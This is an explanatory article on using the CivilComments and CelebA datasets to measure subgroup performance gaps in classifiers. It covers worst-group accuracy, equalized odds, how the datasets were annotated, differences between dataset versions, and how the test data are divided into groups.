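# CivilComments and CelebA as benchmarks for measuring subgroup performance disparities in classifiers

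## What a subgroup disparity is and why these two datasets are used to measure it

A subgroup disparity is a difference in a classifier's performance between recognisable groups of examples. Machine-learning researchers use two public datasets, CivilComments and CelebA, to measure such disparities. CivilComments contains comments that readers posted under online news articles, and the task is to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the usual task is to tell whether the person has blond hair. A classifier can do well on either dataset as a whole and still fail on a subgroup, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims or photographs of blond men.

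### How a high average can coexist with a failing group

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers first compute a score, often between 0 and 1, that should be higher when the input is more likely to belong to the positive class ("toxic" or "blond", for example). They then assign the input to that class if the score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a comment that scores 0.7 counts as toxic and one that scores 0.3 does not. Lowering the threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones, so error rates depend on both the model and the threshold.

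An evaluator measures how often the model's decisions are right on a test set of examples that the model did not see in training. Each example has a true label, which is the answer the evaluator treats as correct. In both datasets the labels came from human annotators, who can be wrong. Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the decision matches the true label.

Here are invented results for a hair-colour classifier on 10,000 test photographs.

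| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 4,800 | 4,560 | 95% |
| Men, not blond | 4,000 | 3,960 | 99% |
| Women, blond | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Men, blond | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The classifier misses most blond men, but they make up only 2% of the photographs, so its average accuracy would still be 94.2% if it missed all of them. Comparing men with women does not expose the problem either, because accuracy is higher for men (96.2%) than for women (94.1%).

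An attribute is a labelled property of an example. In this example it is perceived gender, which CelebA's annotators judged from a person's appearance and which the dataset stores as "Male", yes or no. A subgroup is every example that shares an attribute, whatever its true label, such as all 4,200 men. A group is the part of a subgroup with a particular true label, such as blond men. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of the groups under study, which is 40% in this example. Results on the real photographs are similar. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier that reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in its worst group.

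Worst-group accuracy also has a use as a guarantee. Suppose that someone applies the classifier to a new collection in which group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the photographs, and that accuracy within each group, $a_g$, stays as it was. Overall accuracy is then

$$\sum_g q_g a_g \;\ge\; \min_g a_g .$$

Changing the proportions of the groups cannot lower a classifier's overall accuracy below its accuracy on the worst group, and the two are equal when every example comes from that group. This holds only for the groups the evaluator has defined. If the classifier is less accurate on blond men over sixty than on other blond men, results for CelebA's four combinations of hair color (blond or not) and gender will not show it.

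### Two kinds of error and equalized odds

The true positive rate is the share of positive examples that the classifier marks as positive, and the true negative rate is the share of negative examples that it marks as negative. Since every example in a group has the same true label, accuracy within a group is one of these two rates. The 40% for blond men is the true positive rate for men, and the 99% for non-blond men is their true negative rate.

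In comment moderation, the two rates correspond to different harms. For comments that mention Muslims, a low true negative rate means that harmless discussion is removed, and a low true positive rate means that abuse of Muslims stays up. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) calls the first harm over-moderation, measured by the false positive rate (one minus the true negative rate), and the second under-moderation, measured by the false negative rate (one minus the true positive rate). A single accuracy figure for all comments about Muslims would not distinguish between the two.

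The standard fairness criterion that compares these rates is equalized odds, which comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write $Y$ for the true label, $\hat Y$ for the decision and $A$ for the attribute, each of them 0 or 1. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1 .$$

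For $y = 1$, the equation requires equal true positive rates, and for $y = 0$, it requires equal false positive rates. The decision may depend on the attribute only through the true label.

Demographic parity, an older and simpler criterion, requires a classifier to give the positive answer equally often in both subgroups. Hardt and colleagues object that a classifier can meet it by choosing carefully in one subgroup and at random in the other, provided that the percentages of positive answers match. They also object that it rules out a perfect classifier whenever the positive label is more common in one subgroup. In the invented table, 17% of the women and 5% of the men are blond, so a classifier that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity but satisfy equalized odds.

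Equalized odds is also an incomplete measure, because it requires rates to be equal across subgroups but not to be good. A classifier that labeled every photograph in the table "not blond" would satisfy it exactly, with a true positive rate of zero for both men and women. Its overall accuracy would be 88%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. An evaluator therefore needs to measure both the difference between subgroups and the performance on the worst group.

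### Why ordinary training produces such gaps

Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization or ERM, picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over all $n$ training examples,

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction for input $x_i$ departs from its label $y_i$. Every example has the same weight, so a group with few examples has little influence on the result. That matters most when the training data contain a spurious correlation, an association that holds in those data but is no proper ground for predicting the label. CelebA has very few blond men, and so, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains, models typically come to treat "man" as a cue for "not blond". The cue is right for nearly all men in the data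 and wrong for precisely the men in the smallest group.

### How the need for real test data arose

Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for moderating online discussion, found the problem in its early toxicity models, which gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced it to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in the test set, then somewhat over half of those containing "gay" were toxic, so a model that labeled every comment containing the word as toxic would have been right more often than not.

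In Google's own account of the episode for developers, an audit found that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic, and that the labels were correct. The frequencies in Dixon and colleagues' paper show a toxic majority for "gay" but not for every term, since the same calculation gives roughly 19% for "muslim" and 11% for "black". Correcting labels would not have helped in either case, because the data had too few harmless comments that used the words.

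To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates with a blank in them, some harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ___"), and filled the blanks with about fifty identity terms. This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because each term appears in the same sentences, a difference in error rates between terms must come from the model's response to the term. They added up the differences as

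$$\sum_{t} \left|\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t\right| ,$$

where FPR is the false positive rate on all the sentences and $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ the rate on sentences with term $t$. They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, presumed harmless and chosen to bring the share of toxic examples for each term into line with the data as a whole. The sum fell by 29%. When they added the same number of random passages instead, it rose by 5%, so the choice of passages made the difference and not the extra data. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

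Dixon and colleagues distinguish this kind of disparity, which they call unintended bias, from unfairness. For example, a model might score every comment containing "gay" above the threshold. If a site deletes comments that score that high, people can no longer discuss the subject there. If the site instead sends those comments to human reviewers first, they may appear sooner than others, and everyone else has to wait. If it reviews every comment and publishes them all in one batch, the bias may not harm any author, even though the model's error rates are the same in all three cases.

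In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they still often relied on identity terms to predict hate speech. On a sample of CivilComments, the false positive rate ranged from 3.3% for Jigsaw's Perspective to 58.4% for Google's Natural Language service. Perspective may have had an advantage because Jigsaw also built the dataset. Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026, and platforms are turning to large language models. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed. None agreed reliably with annotators from those communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

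The best-known case in computer vision is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru tested the systems on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled by gender and skin type. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but the error rate was between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Grouping by gender or skin type alone would have shown a smaller gap. Because the European photographs tended to be sharper, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African photographs, which were of consistent quality, and all three systems again did worst on darker-skinned women.

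The early template tests cover only the terms that someone thought to list, in sentences far simpler than what people write. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, point out that a list of terms would miss a phrase such as "people who do not believe in any god". When they ran Perspective's models on real comments, they found more bias than on the templates. Early datasets were also small. The 1,270 parliamentarians include only about 270 darker-skinned women, and much fairness research used tables of a few thousand rows, such as the records of Florida defendants that journalists collected to test COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending. Tables of that size provide little data for training a modern neural network, and when an evaluator splits them by several attributes and by true label, the smallest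 groups contain too few people for a firm estimate.

### The two datasets

Borkan and colleagues built CivilComments to fill this gap for text. It has 1.8 million real comments with toxicity labels, and annotators also labeled about 450,000 of them for mentions of demographic identities. A mention does not indicate the writer's own identity. Most later work uses CivilComments-WILDS, a version with 448,000 comments and fixed training and test splits, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prepared for *WILDS*, a collection of ten benchmarks. They track eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Splitting each by true label gives 16 groups, and a model's result is the lowest true positive or true negative rate among them. The groups can overlap. For example, the harmless comment "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?"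 belongs to two of them.

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA to train and test systems that recognise facial attributes, not to study fairness. A professional labelling company annotated the dataset's roughly 200,000 photographs of 10,000 celebrities for 40 attributes. The paper reports one accuracy figure per attribute, such as 95% for blond hair. Sagawa and colleagues later used CelebA to test group performance, with hair colour as the label and perceived gender as the spurious attribute, which gives four groups. Blond men appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, less than 1%, so a classifier trained in the standard way can perform poorly on them.

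CivilComments contains real comments and CelebA contains real photographs, while some other benchmarks are artificial. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds, for example, by pasting pictures of birds onto land and water backgrounds, and its smallest group has 56 training images. Researchers still use CivilComments and CelebA together. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) and *ProME* (2026) test new training methods on both datasets, and *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) applies the CelebA task to models not specifically trained on it.

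### The order of work

To measure a disparity on either dataset, an evaluator first examines what the labels record and how annotators produced them, because this determines what later results can mean. The evaluator then divides the test data into groups, chooses metrics, and estimates how far each measurement could be off by chance. A baseline model from standard training shows how large the gap is, and experiments on that model can show what causes it. If people will use the model's scores as probabilities, or let the model decline to answer when it is unsure, the evaluator also has to check whether the scores match observed frequencies in each subgroup. The evaluator can compare methods that aim to close the gap only after these steps. A surprising result in that comparison is a reason to recheck the labels for errors and annotator disagreement. The last step is to determine whether the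 finding carries over to a classifier in use, with other users and other content, which requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

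## What the two datasets contain and how their labels were made

### Where the comments came from

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin that about 50 independent English-language news sites around the world used between 2015 and 2017. When the company behind it closed in 2017, it put its public comments in an open archive for researchers. According to the documentation for TensorFlow, a Google software library that distributes a copy of the data, the archive contains the text of each comment, the article and publication it appeared under, the time of posting, and "civility" labels from commenters. It has no user IDs, so an evaluator cannot tell who wrote a comment or whether the same person wrote several.

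Jigsaw then sponsored the labelling and used the labelled comments in a 2019 competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants had to predict toxicity while limiting bias related to mentions of identity.

The competition files include some data from the original sites, such as whether a comment was approved or rejected and how many readers marked it "funny" or "sad". These data are separate from Jigsaw's toxicity labels and can conflict with them. For example, the first training comment, shown on the Hugging Face dataset page *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, begins "This is so cool" and ends by congratulating someone on a great idea. Its status is "rejected", but none of the four raters who later read it for Jigsaw found it toxic.

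### How raters judged toxicity

The raters worked through Figure Eight, a crowd-work platform that Appen later bought. They read a comment and rated its toxicity as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Borkan and colleagues define toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. The raters also answered questions about particular kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults.

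The raters who produced the main labels could not see what a reply was responding to, so they had to guess whether a comment like "You would know all about that" was a compliment or an insult. TensorFlow also distributes a set of 9,969 comments for which later raters could read the previous comment.

Jigsaw scored each label on a comment as the fraction of raters who thought it applied, so a comment that seven out of ten raters found toxic has a toxicity of 0.7. An answer of "Hard to Say" therefore lowers the score as much as an answer of "Not Toxic". To get a yes-or-no label, most users of the data count a comment as toxic if its toxicity is at least 0.5.

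Sources differ on how many raters read each comment. Some give a minimum of ten, but VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments*, a news report on Jigsaw's later release of the individual ratings, gives a range of three to ten, with thousands of raters for a few comments. Jigsaw attributed those exceptions to sampling and to its methods for keeping raters accurate. In *Bias Discovery Within Human Raters*, Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues (2022) count 15,855,266 toxicity ratings from 8,899 raters for 1,804,874 comments in the released data. That is an average of 8.8 per comment, which fits the lower range.

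The number of raters matters most for comments near the threshold. Suppose 30% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic. If ten of them read it, the chance that at least five call it toxic is 15%. If only four read it, the chance that at least two do is 35%. Comments with few raters are therefore more likely to fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance, and the yes-or-no label doesn't show this. The Kaggle files give the number of raters for each comment, so an evaluator can check whether a result changes when comments with few raters are excluded.

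In *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023) counted how many of the roughly two million comments pass the threshold of one half on each of the seven toxicity labels.

| Label | Comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 159,782 | 8.0% |
| Insult | 118,079 | 5.9% |
| Identity attack | 14,761 | 0.7% |
| Obscene | 10,671 | 0.5% |
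| Sexually explicit | 5,127 | 0.3% |
| Threat | 4,725 | 0.2% |
| Severe toxicity | 13 | under 0.01% |

Most toxic comments in CivilComments are insults. Attacks on people for their identity are less than a tenth as common as toxic comments overall. Severe toxicity is so rare at this threshold that Duchêne and colleagues dropped the label from their experiments.

### How raters marked identity mentions

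For part of the data, raters answered a second set of questions, such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" For each question they picked from a list, and they could choose several options. The released data have 24 identity columns:

| Question | Options |
|---|---|
| Gender | Male, female, transgender, other gender |
| Sexual orientation | Heterosexual, homosexual (gay or lesbian), bisexual, other sexual orientation |
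| Religion | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other religion |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, White, Asian, Latino, other race or ethnicity |
| Disability | Physical, intellectual or learning, psychiatric or mental illness, other disability |

Borkan and colleagues leave "Asian" out of their printed list of identity options, but it appears in both the data and their results. They chose the options to balance covering many identities, keeping raters accurate and having enough examples of each.

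The identity labels are also fractions, and users usually apply the same threshold of one half. They are based on fewer judgements than the toxicity labels. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues report that 4,592 raters gave 2,597,365 identity annotations on 405,159 comments, which works out to 6.4 per comment.

The identity columns are empty for the 1.55 million comments without identity labels, including the friendly comment quoted above. An empty cell means that nobody checked the comment for identities, not that the comment mentions none. Many data-processing scripts replace empty cells with zeros, which would mislabel an unchecked comment about Muslims as one that does not mention them.

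### What the selection of comments does to the sample

According to Marchiori Manerba and colleagues, Jigsaw selected about 250,000 comments for identity labelling at random, then used model predictions and word matching to find roughly 250,000 more that probably mentioned an identity. These figures are approximate and add up to more than the 448,000 identity-labelled comments in the released data. Borkan and colleagues say the models came from earlier rounds of identity labelling. In an entirely random sample, most comments would have mentioned no identity on the list, and the rarer identities would hardly have appeared.

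As a result, the labelled comments mention identities far more often than ordinary comments on these sites did. If an identity appears in 2% of the random half and 20% of the preselected half, it appears in 11% of the combined sample, and ten out of eleven comments that mention it come from the preselected half. The data are therefore unsuitable for estimating how often people on news sites talk about Muslims or gay people.

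The inflated frequencies do not by themselves distort accuracy measured within a group, because that accuracy does not depend on the group's size. The mix of comments within the group is a bigger worry, because explicit mentions are probably over-represented. A model or a word list detects "Muslims" more easily than an indirect reference to people who attend a certain mosque. If a toxicity classifier reacts mainly to explicit identity words, as the early Perspective models did, its measured error rate on such a sample could be higher than on all comments about the same people. An evaluator cannot correct for this by keeping only the random half, because the released files do not record how each comment was selected.

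Oversampling comments that mention identities should also raise the share of toxic comments above that of the full archive, because such comments are toxic more often than average.

### How toxicity varies with the identity mentioned

Borkan and colleagues report toxicity rates for five identities in the Kaggle training data. Toxicity rates for the eight identities in CivilComments-WILDS can be calculated from its published test-set counts.

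| Identity mentioned | Toxic, Kaggle training data | Toxic, WILDS test data |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 8.0% | – |
| Male | 15.0% | 15.4% |
| Female | 13.7% | 13.8% |
| Transgender | 21.3% | part of LGBTQ |
| Heterosexual | 22.8% | – |
| Homosexual | 28.4% | part of LGBTQ |
| LGBTQ | – | 27.5% |
| Christian | – | 9.4% |
| Muslim | – | 23.3% |
| Other religions | – | 14.9% |
| Black | – | 31.5% |
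| White | – | 28.2% |

Some of these rates are based on little data. Only 1,291 training comments mention heterosexual people and 2,499 mention transgender people, compared with 53,429 that mention women.

The toxicity rate is above 8% for every identity in the table, but it varies widely. Comments that mention Christians are toxic only slightly more often than average, while those that mention Black people are toxic almost four times as often. Comments that mention White people are toxic nearly as often as those that mention Black people, so the pattern does not simply follow which groups are most often the targets of abuse. The toxicity label does not record whom a comment attacks. If a reader mentions White voters and then calls a politician an idiot, the comment counts towards the 28.2% toxicity rate for comments that mention White people.

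Even at these rates, most comments that mention any given identity are non-toxic, including 72% of those that mention homosexuality. By contrast, somewhat over half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic in the Wikipedia data used to train Jigsaw's early models. In CivilComments, a classifier whose only input was that a comment mentioned gay people would be right most often by predicting non-toxic.

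A mention of homosexuality can still cause false positives, because a classifier combines it with other evidence. The odds of toxicity are 0.08/0.92, or about 0.087, for all comments and 0.284/0.716, or about 0.40, for those that mention homosexuality, which is higher by a factor of about 4.6. Suppose a harmless comment contains a few heated words that would give it a 25% chance of being toxic, or odds of one to three. A classifier that treats the mention as independent evidence multiplies those odds by 4.6, to about 1.5 to one. This raises the probability to 60%, above a threshold of 0.5. Real classifiers are more complex, but the calculation shows how the mention can change decisions on borderline comments even though most comments that contain it are not toxic.

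### Which version of CivilComments a result uses

Papers that report results on "CivilComments" may use any of several versions of the dataset. The versions contain the same comments or a subset of them, but differ in their splits, their identity labels and what users must do to get binary labels.

| Version | Training | Validation | Test | Identity labels | Toxicity label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
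| Kaggle | 1,804,874 | 97,320 (public test) | 97,320 (private test) | 24, for some comments | Fraction, toxic from 0.5 |
| TensorFlow, default | 1,804,874 | 97,320 | 97,320 | None | Fraction |
| TensorFlow, identities | 405,130 | 21,293 | 21,577 | 24 | Fraction |
| Hugging Face, civil_comments | 1,804,874 | 97,320 | 97,320 | None | Fraction |
| WILDS | 269,038 | 45,180 | 133,782 | 8, some of them merged | Majority vote |

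Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"* lists the text and the seven toxicity labels but no identity columns, so that version alone is not enough to measure subgroup disparities. TensorFlow's default version also lacks identity columns. Hugging Face's separate copy of the Kaggle data has all 24.

In the Kaggle competition, only identities with more than 500 test examples counted towards an entry's score, according to the official description reproduced in Papers With Code 2's *Civil Comments*. Nine identities qualified: male, female, homosexual, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, White, and psychiatric or mental illness.

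CivilComments-WILDS merges some identities to make its groups larger. Its LGBTQ label covers homosexual, bisexual, transgender, other sexual orientation and other gender. Its "other religions" label covers Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religion, so results for that group are partly results for atheists. WILDS leaves out psychiatric or mental illness because there were too few examples for an accurate estimate.

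The WILDS version of CivilComments also has its own splits. To get a larger test set, WILDS combines the Kaggle test articles with twice as many articles from the Kaggle training data. The validation set comes from other Kaggle training articles. All comments on an article stay in the same split, so a model is not tested on a discussion it partly saw in training.

The two Kaggle test sets contain 42,870 comments with identity labels, and all of them are in the WILDS test set. The remaining 90,912 comments in the WILDS test set (68%) come from the Kaggle training data. The Kaggle, TensorFlow and Hugging Face training splits include these 90,912 comments and their labels, so a toxicity model trained on any of these splits may score too high on the WILDS test set. Many public toxicity models were trained on this data, so evaluators should find out which split a model was trained on before testing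 it on WILDS.

Average accuracies on different versions of CivilComments can't be compared directly. A classifier that labels every comment non-toxic is 92% accurate on the full Kaggle data, but it should be less accurate on the identity-labelled comments, since a larger share of them are toxic.

Ties are a smaller source of differences. A comment with four raters can have a toxicity of exactly 0.5, which is toxic under Kaggle's rule but not under a rule that requires more than half of the raters to call it toxic. Anyone who converts the fractions to binary labels should state which rule they used.

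### CelebA's photographs and splits

CelebA comes from the Multimedia Laboratory (MMLAB) at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. It contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, about 20 per person, according to MMLAB's official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*. Each photograph has labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes and the positions of five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. With more than eight million attribute labels, CelebA was 20 times as large as any earlier public dataset of its kind, according to *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*.

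The photographs come from CelebFaces, an older collection for face recognition research, so CelebA also records which photographs show the same person. The page offers each photograph in its original form and in a version that MMLAB aligned and cropped around the face. A necklace or necktie may be visible in only one version, so researchers should report which one they gave the classifier.

CelebA's recommended split puts about 80% of the photographs in the training set and roughly 20,000 in each of the validation and test sets. No person appears in more than one set. Otherwise, a classifier could recognise a famous person from the training set and predict that she is blond without using her hair. This separation depends on the dataset's identity labels, which contain some mistakes. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, found a few further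 errors in a version cleaned by other researchers, which has 197,477 photographs of 9,996 people.

### What is known about CelebA's labels

As Wu and colleagues point out, CelebA's creators say nothing about how the labels were made except that a professional labelling company made them, and they do not estimate how accurate or consistent the labels are. It is unclear how many people looked at each photograph, what instructions they had, whether they saw the original or the cropped version, and what happened when they disagreed.

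CelebA gives an evaluator much less information about ambiguous cases than CivilComments does. A toxicity score of 0.5 in CivilComments shows that the raters were split, and the individual ratings are public. CelebA labels a woman with dark blond hair as either blond or not, and nothing in the data shows that the case was borderline.

The 40 attributes, in a rough grouping, are:

| Kind | Attributes |
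|---|---|
| Hair | Bald, Bangs, Black Hair, Blond Hair, Brown Hair, Gray Hair, Receding Hairline, Straight Hair, Wavy Hair |
| Facial hair | 5 o'Clock Shadow, Goatee, Mustache, No Beard, Sideburns |
| Features and skin | Arched Eyebrows, Bags Under Eyes, Big Lips, Big Nose, Bushy Eyebrows, Double Chin, High Cheekbones, Narrow Eyes, Oval Face, Pale Skin, Pointy Nose, Rosy Cheeks |
| Makeup and accessories | Eyeglasses, Heavy Makeup, Wearing Earrings, Wearing Hat, Wearing Lipstick, Wearing Necklace, Wearing Necktie |
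| Expression | Mouth Slightly Open, Smiling |
| The person as a whole | Attractive, Chubby, Male, Young |
| The photograph | Blurry |

Some CelebA labels, such as Eyeglasses, are close to matters of fact. Others, such as Attractive and Big Nose, are opinions or have no obvious cut-off. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) note that the documentation does not explain how annotators handled ambiguous cases when assigning "Male", the label for perceived gender.

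CelebA records each hair colour as a separate yes-or-no attribute, so the "not blond" class in the hair-colour task includes people with black, brown or gray hair, bald people, and anyone whose hair is hidden under a hat. A classifier may be much more accurate on some of these groups than on others, and accuracy on non-blond men averages over all of them. The "No Beard" attribute is phrased negatively, so a person with a beard should have the value "no".

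### How strongly CelebA's attributes go together

Many of the 40 attributes occur together. Park and He computed the correlation between every pair of attributes, excluding Attractive, across all 202,599 photographs. The strongest positive correlation is between Heavy Makeup and Wearing Lipstick, at 0.802. Male has a correlation of −0.789 with Wearing Lipstick and −0.667 with Heavy Makeup.

For yes-or-no attributes, it is possible to turn a correlation into a difference between two rates. If $r$ is the correlation between attributes $A$ and $B$, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of photographs that have them, then

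$$\Pr(B = 1 \mid A = 1) - \Pr(B = 1 \mid A = 0) = r \,\sqrt{\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{p_A(1-p_A)}} .$$

The square root is close to 1 when both shares are near one half, as they seem to be here. In about 10,000 CelebA photographs that Wu and colleagues examined for another purpose, 44% had the label Male, 48% Wearing Lipstick and 40% Heavy Makeup. The share of photographs with lipstick is therefore roughly 79 percentage points higher among women than among men, and the share with heavy makeup is about 66 points higher.

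Park and He also sorted the attributes into seven clusters according to these correlations. One large cluster combines makeup with "Young", "Smiling" and "High Cheekbones". Another combines "Male" with facial hair, neckties, and signs of age and body size. The photographs show celebrities, many of them at public events, and reflect the conventions of such pictures. Some of the correlation may also come from the annotators, who may well have used lipstick as a clue when judging whether a person was male. CelebA has no independent record of gender to check those labels against.

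A gap between men and women in CelebA is therefore also, to a large extent, a gap between faces without and with makeup. When a hair-colour classifier misses blond men, it may be responding to face shape, short hair, a beard or the absence of lipstick, and worst-group accuracy is the same in each case. Comparing blond women with and without makeup would help separate the effect of makeup from that of perceived gender, which is constant in this comparison. The same comparison among men is much harder because CelebA has so few men with lipstick.

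The correlations also affect which tasks are worth testing. Researchers can choose any attribute as the label and any other as the subgroup, but some pairs leave almost no images in one of the groups. With "Wearing Lipstick" as the label and "Male" as the subgroup attribute, the group of men wearing lipstick would be tiny, and some of its members might be annotation mistakes, given how the labels were made.

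### Licences and terms of use

Jigsaw released its CivilComments labels under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that lets owners give up their copyright as far as the law allows. The comment text is also under CC0. Anyone may copy, change and redistribute the data, including for commercial purposes.

CelebA is more restricted. MMLAB makes it available for non-commercial research only, and states that the photographs come from the Internet and are not its property. According to a copy of the README on DagsHub, a site for sharing data and code, educational use is also allowed and the creators do not own the copyright in the images. MMLAB therefore cannot grant permission on behalf of the photographers. A university group can use CelebA to compare training methods, but a company would first have to check whether the terms allow it to test a commercial face-analysis product on the dataset.

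## Dividing the test data into groups

Worst-group accuracy depends on the list of groups as well as the classifier. Most papers use 16 overlapping groups for CivilComments and four separate ones for CelebA. Several other lists are in use, and the same toxicity classifier can score 57% on one list and 75% on another.

### The 16 groups of CivilComments-WILDS

Evaluators group comments by whether they are toxic and whether they mention each of the eight identities. Koh and colleagues decide each of these nine yes-or-no labels by majority vote among the raters. A comment that only two of six raters marked as mentioning Muslims therefore gets the same label for that identity as a comment that no rater marked.

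A comment gets the merged LGBTQ label if at least one of the five original labels behind it is a yes, and the merged "other religions" label works the same way. Votes for different original labels are not added together. Suppose two of six raters chose "homosexual" and two others chose "bisexual". Four of the six saw an LGBTQ identity, but neither original label has a majority, so the comment does not count as an LGBTQ mention.

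The merging leaves every identity with at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic test comments. Koh and colleagues dropped one identity, psychiatric or mental illness, for lack of data. Baseline models seemed to do better on it than on the others, so it would probably not have been the worst group.

Each identity then gives two groups, one toxic and one non-toxic, with these sizes in the test set:

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments |
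|---|---|---|
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 |
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 |

These numbers add up to 71,854, but they cover fewer comments than that because a comment that mentions several identities appears in several rows. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) counted 108,121 training comments that mention at least one of the eight identities, or 40% of the training set. If the share is the same in the test set, about 54,000 test comments mention at least one identity, with an average of 1.3 identities each.

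The remaining 60% of comments count towards average accuracy but not towards worst-group accuracy. Many mention no identity, and others mention one that is not on the list, such as Asian people, Latino people or people with a disability. A model could flag harmless comments about Asian people at a very high rate without changing its worst-group accuracy, unless those comments also mentioned a listed identity. Overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy on any new mixture of the 16 groups, but it can on a collection that contains many comments from outside them.

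### Why the groups are split by toxicity

Koh and colleagues split the comments about each identity into toxic and non-toxic groups. They did this because a model could otherwise have the same accuracy on two identities, even if most of its errors were harmless comments flagged as toxic for one and toxic comments missed for the other.

Published results show how much the split matters. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which proposes a training method for data without group labels, reports a standard model's accuracy in all 16 groups. The last column below averages each pair of accuracies, weighted by the test-set sizes above.

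| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic | Toxic | Both together (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 93.0% | 66.6% | 88.9% |
| Female | 94.7% | 64.7% | 90.6% |
| LGBTQ | 82.2% | 72.1% | 79.4% |
| Christian | 96.3% | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| Muslim | 89.4% | 62.1% | 83.0% |
| Other religions | 93.4% | 62.9% | 88.9% |
| Black | 74.6% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| White | 84.7% | 68.6% | 80.2% |

When toxic and non-toxic comments are scored together, the model appears to do best on comments that mention Christians. But it misses more than four in ten of the toxic comments in that subgroup, which is the worst result for any group when the two kinds are scored separately. These misses barely affect the combined score because 91% of the comments that mention Christians are non-toxic. Comments that mention Black people have the worst combined score, yet the model catches a larger share of the toxic comments there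 than for any other identity.

The same pattern appears in a second model, which Koh and colleagues trained to balance its losses on toxic and non-toxic comments. They report its accuracy for the same 16 groups. When these figures are combined as before, accuracy is again highest on comments that mention Christians (90.4%) and lowest on comments that mention Black people (74.5%), although toxic comments that mention Christians have the lowest accuracy of the 16 groups (69.2%).

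### The four groups of CelebA

The standard rule for CelebA comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who cross the attributes "Blond Hair" and "Male". This puts every photograph in exactly one of four groups.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
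| All | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Two papers on training methods, *ExMap* (2024) and *Mind the GAP* (2024), report the same counts for all three CelebA splits, including 180 blond men in the test set. In the training set, 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men are blond.

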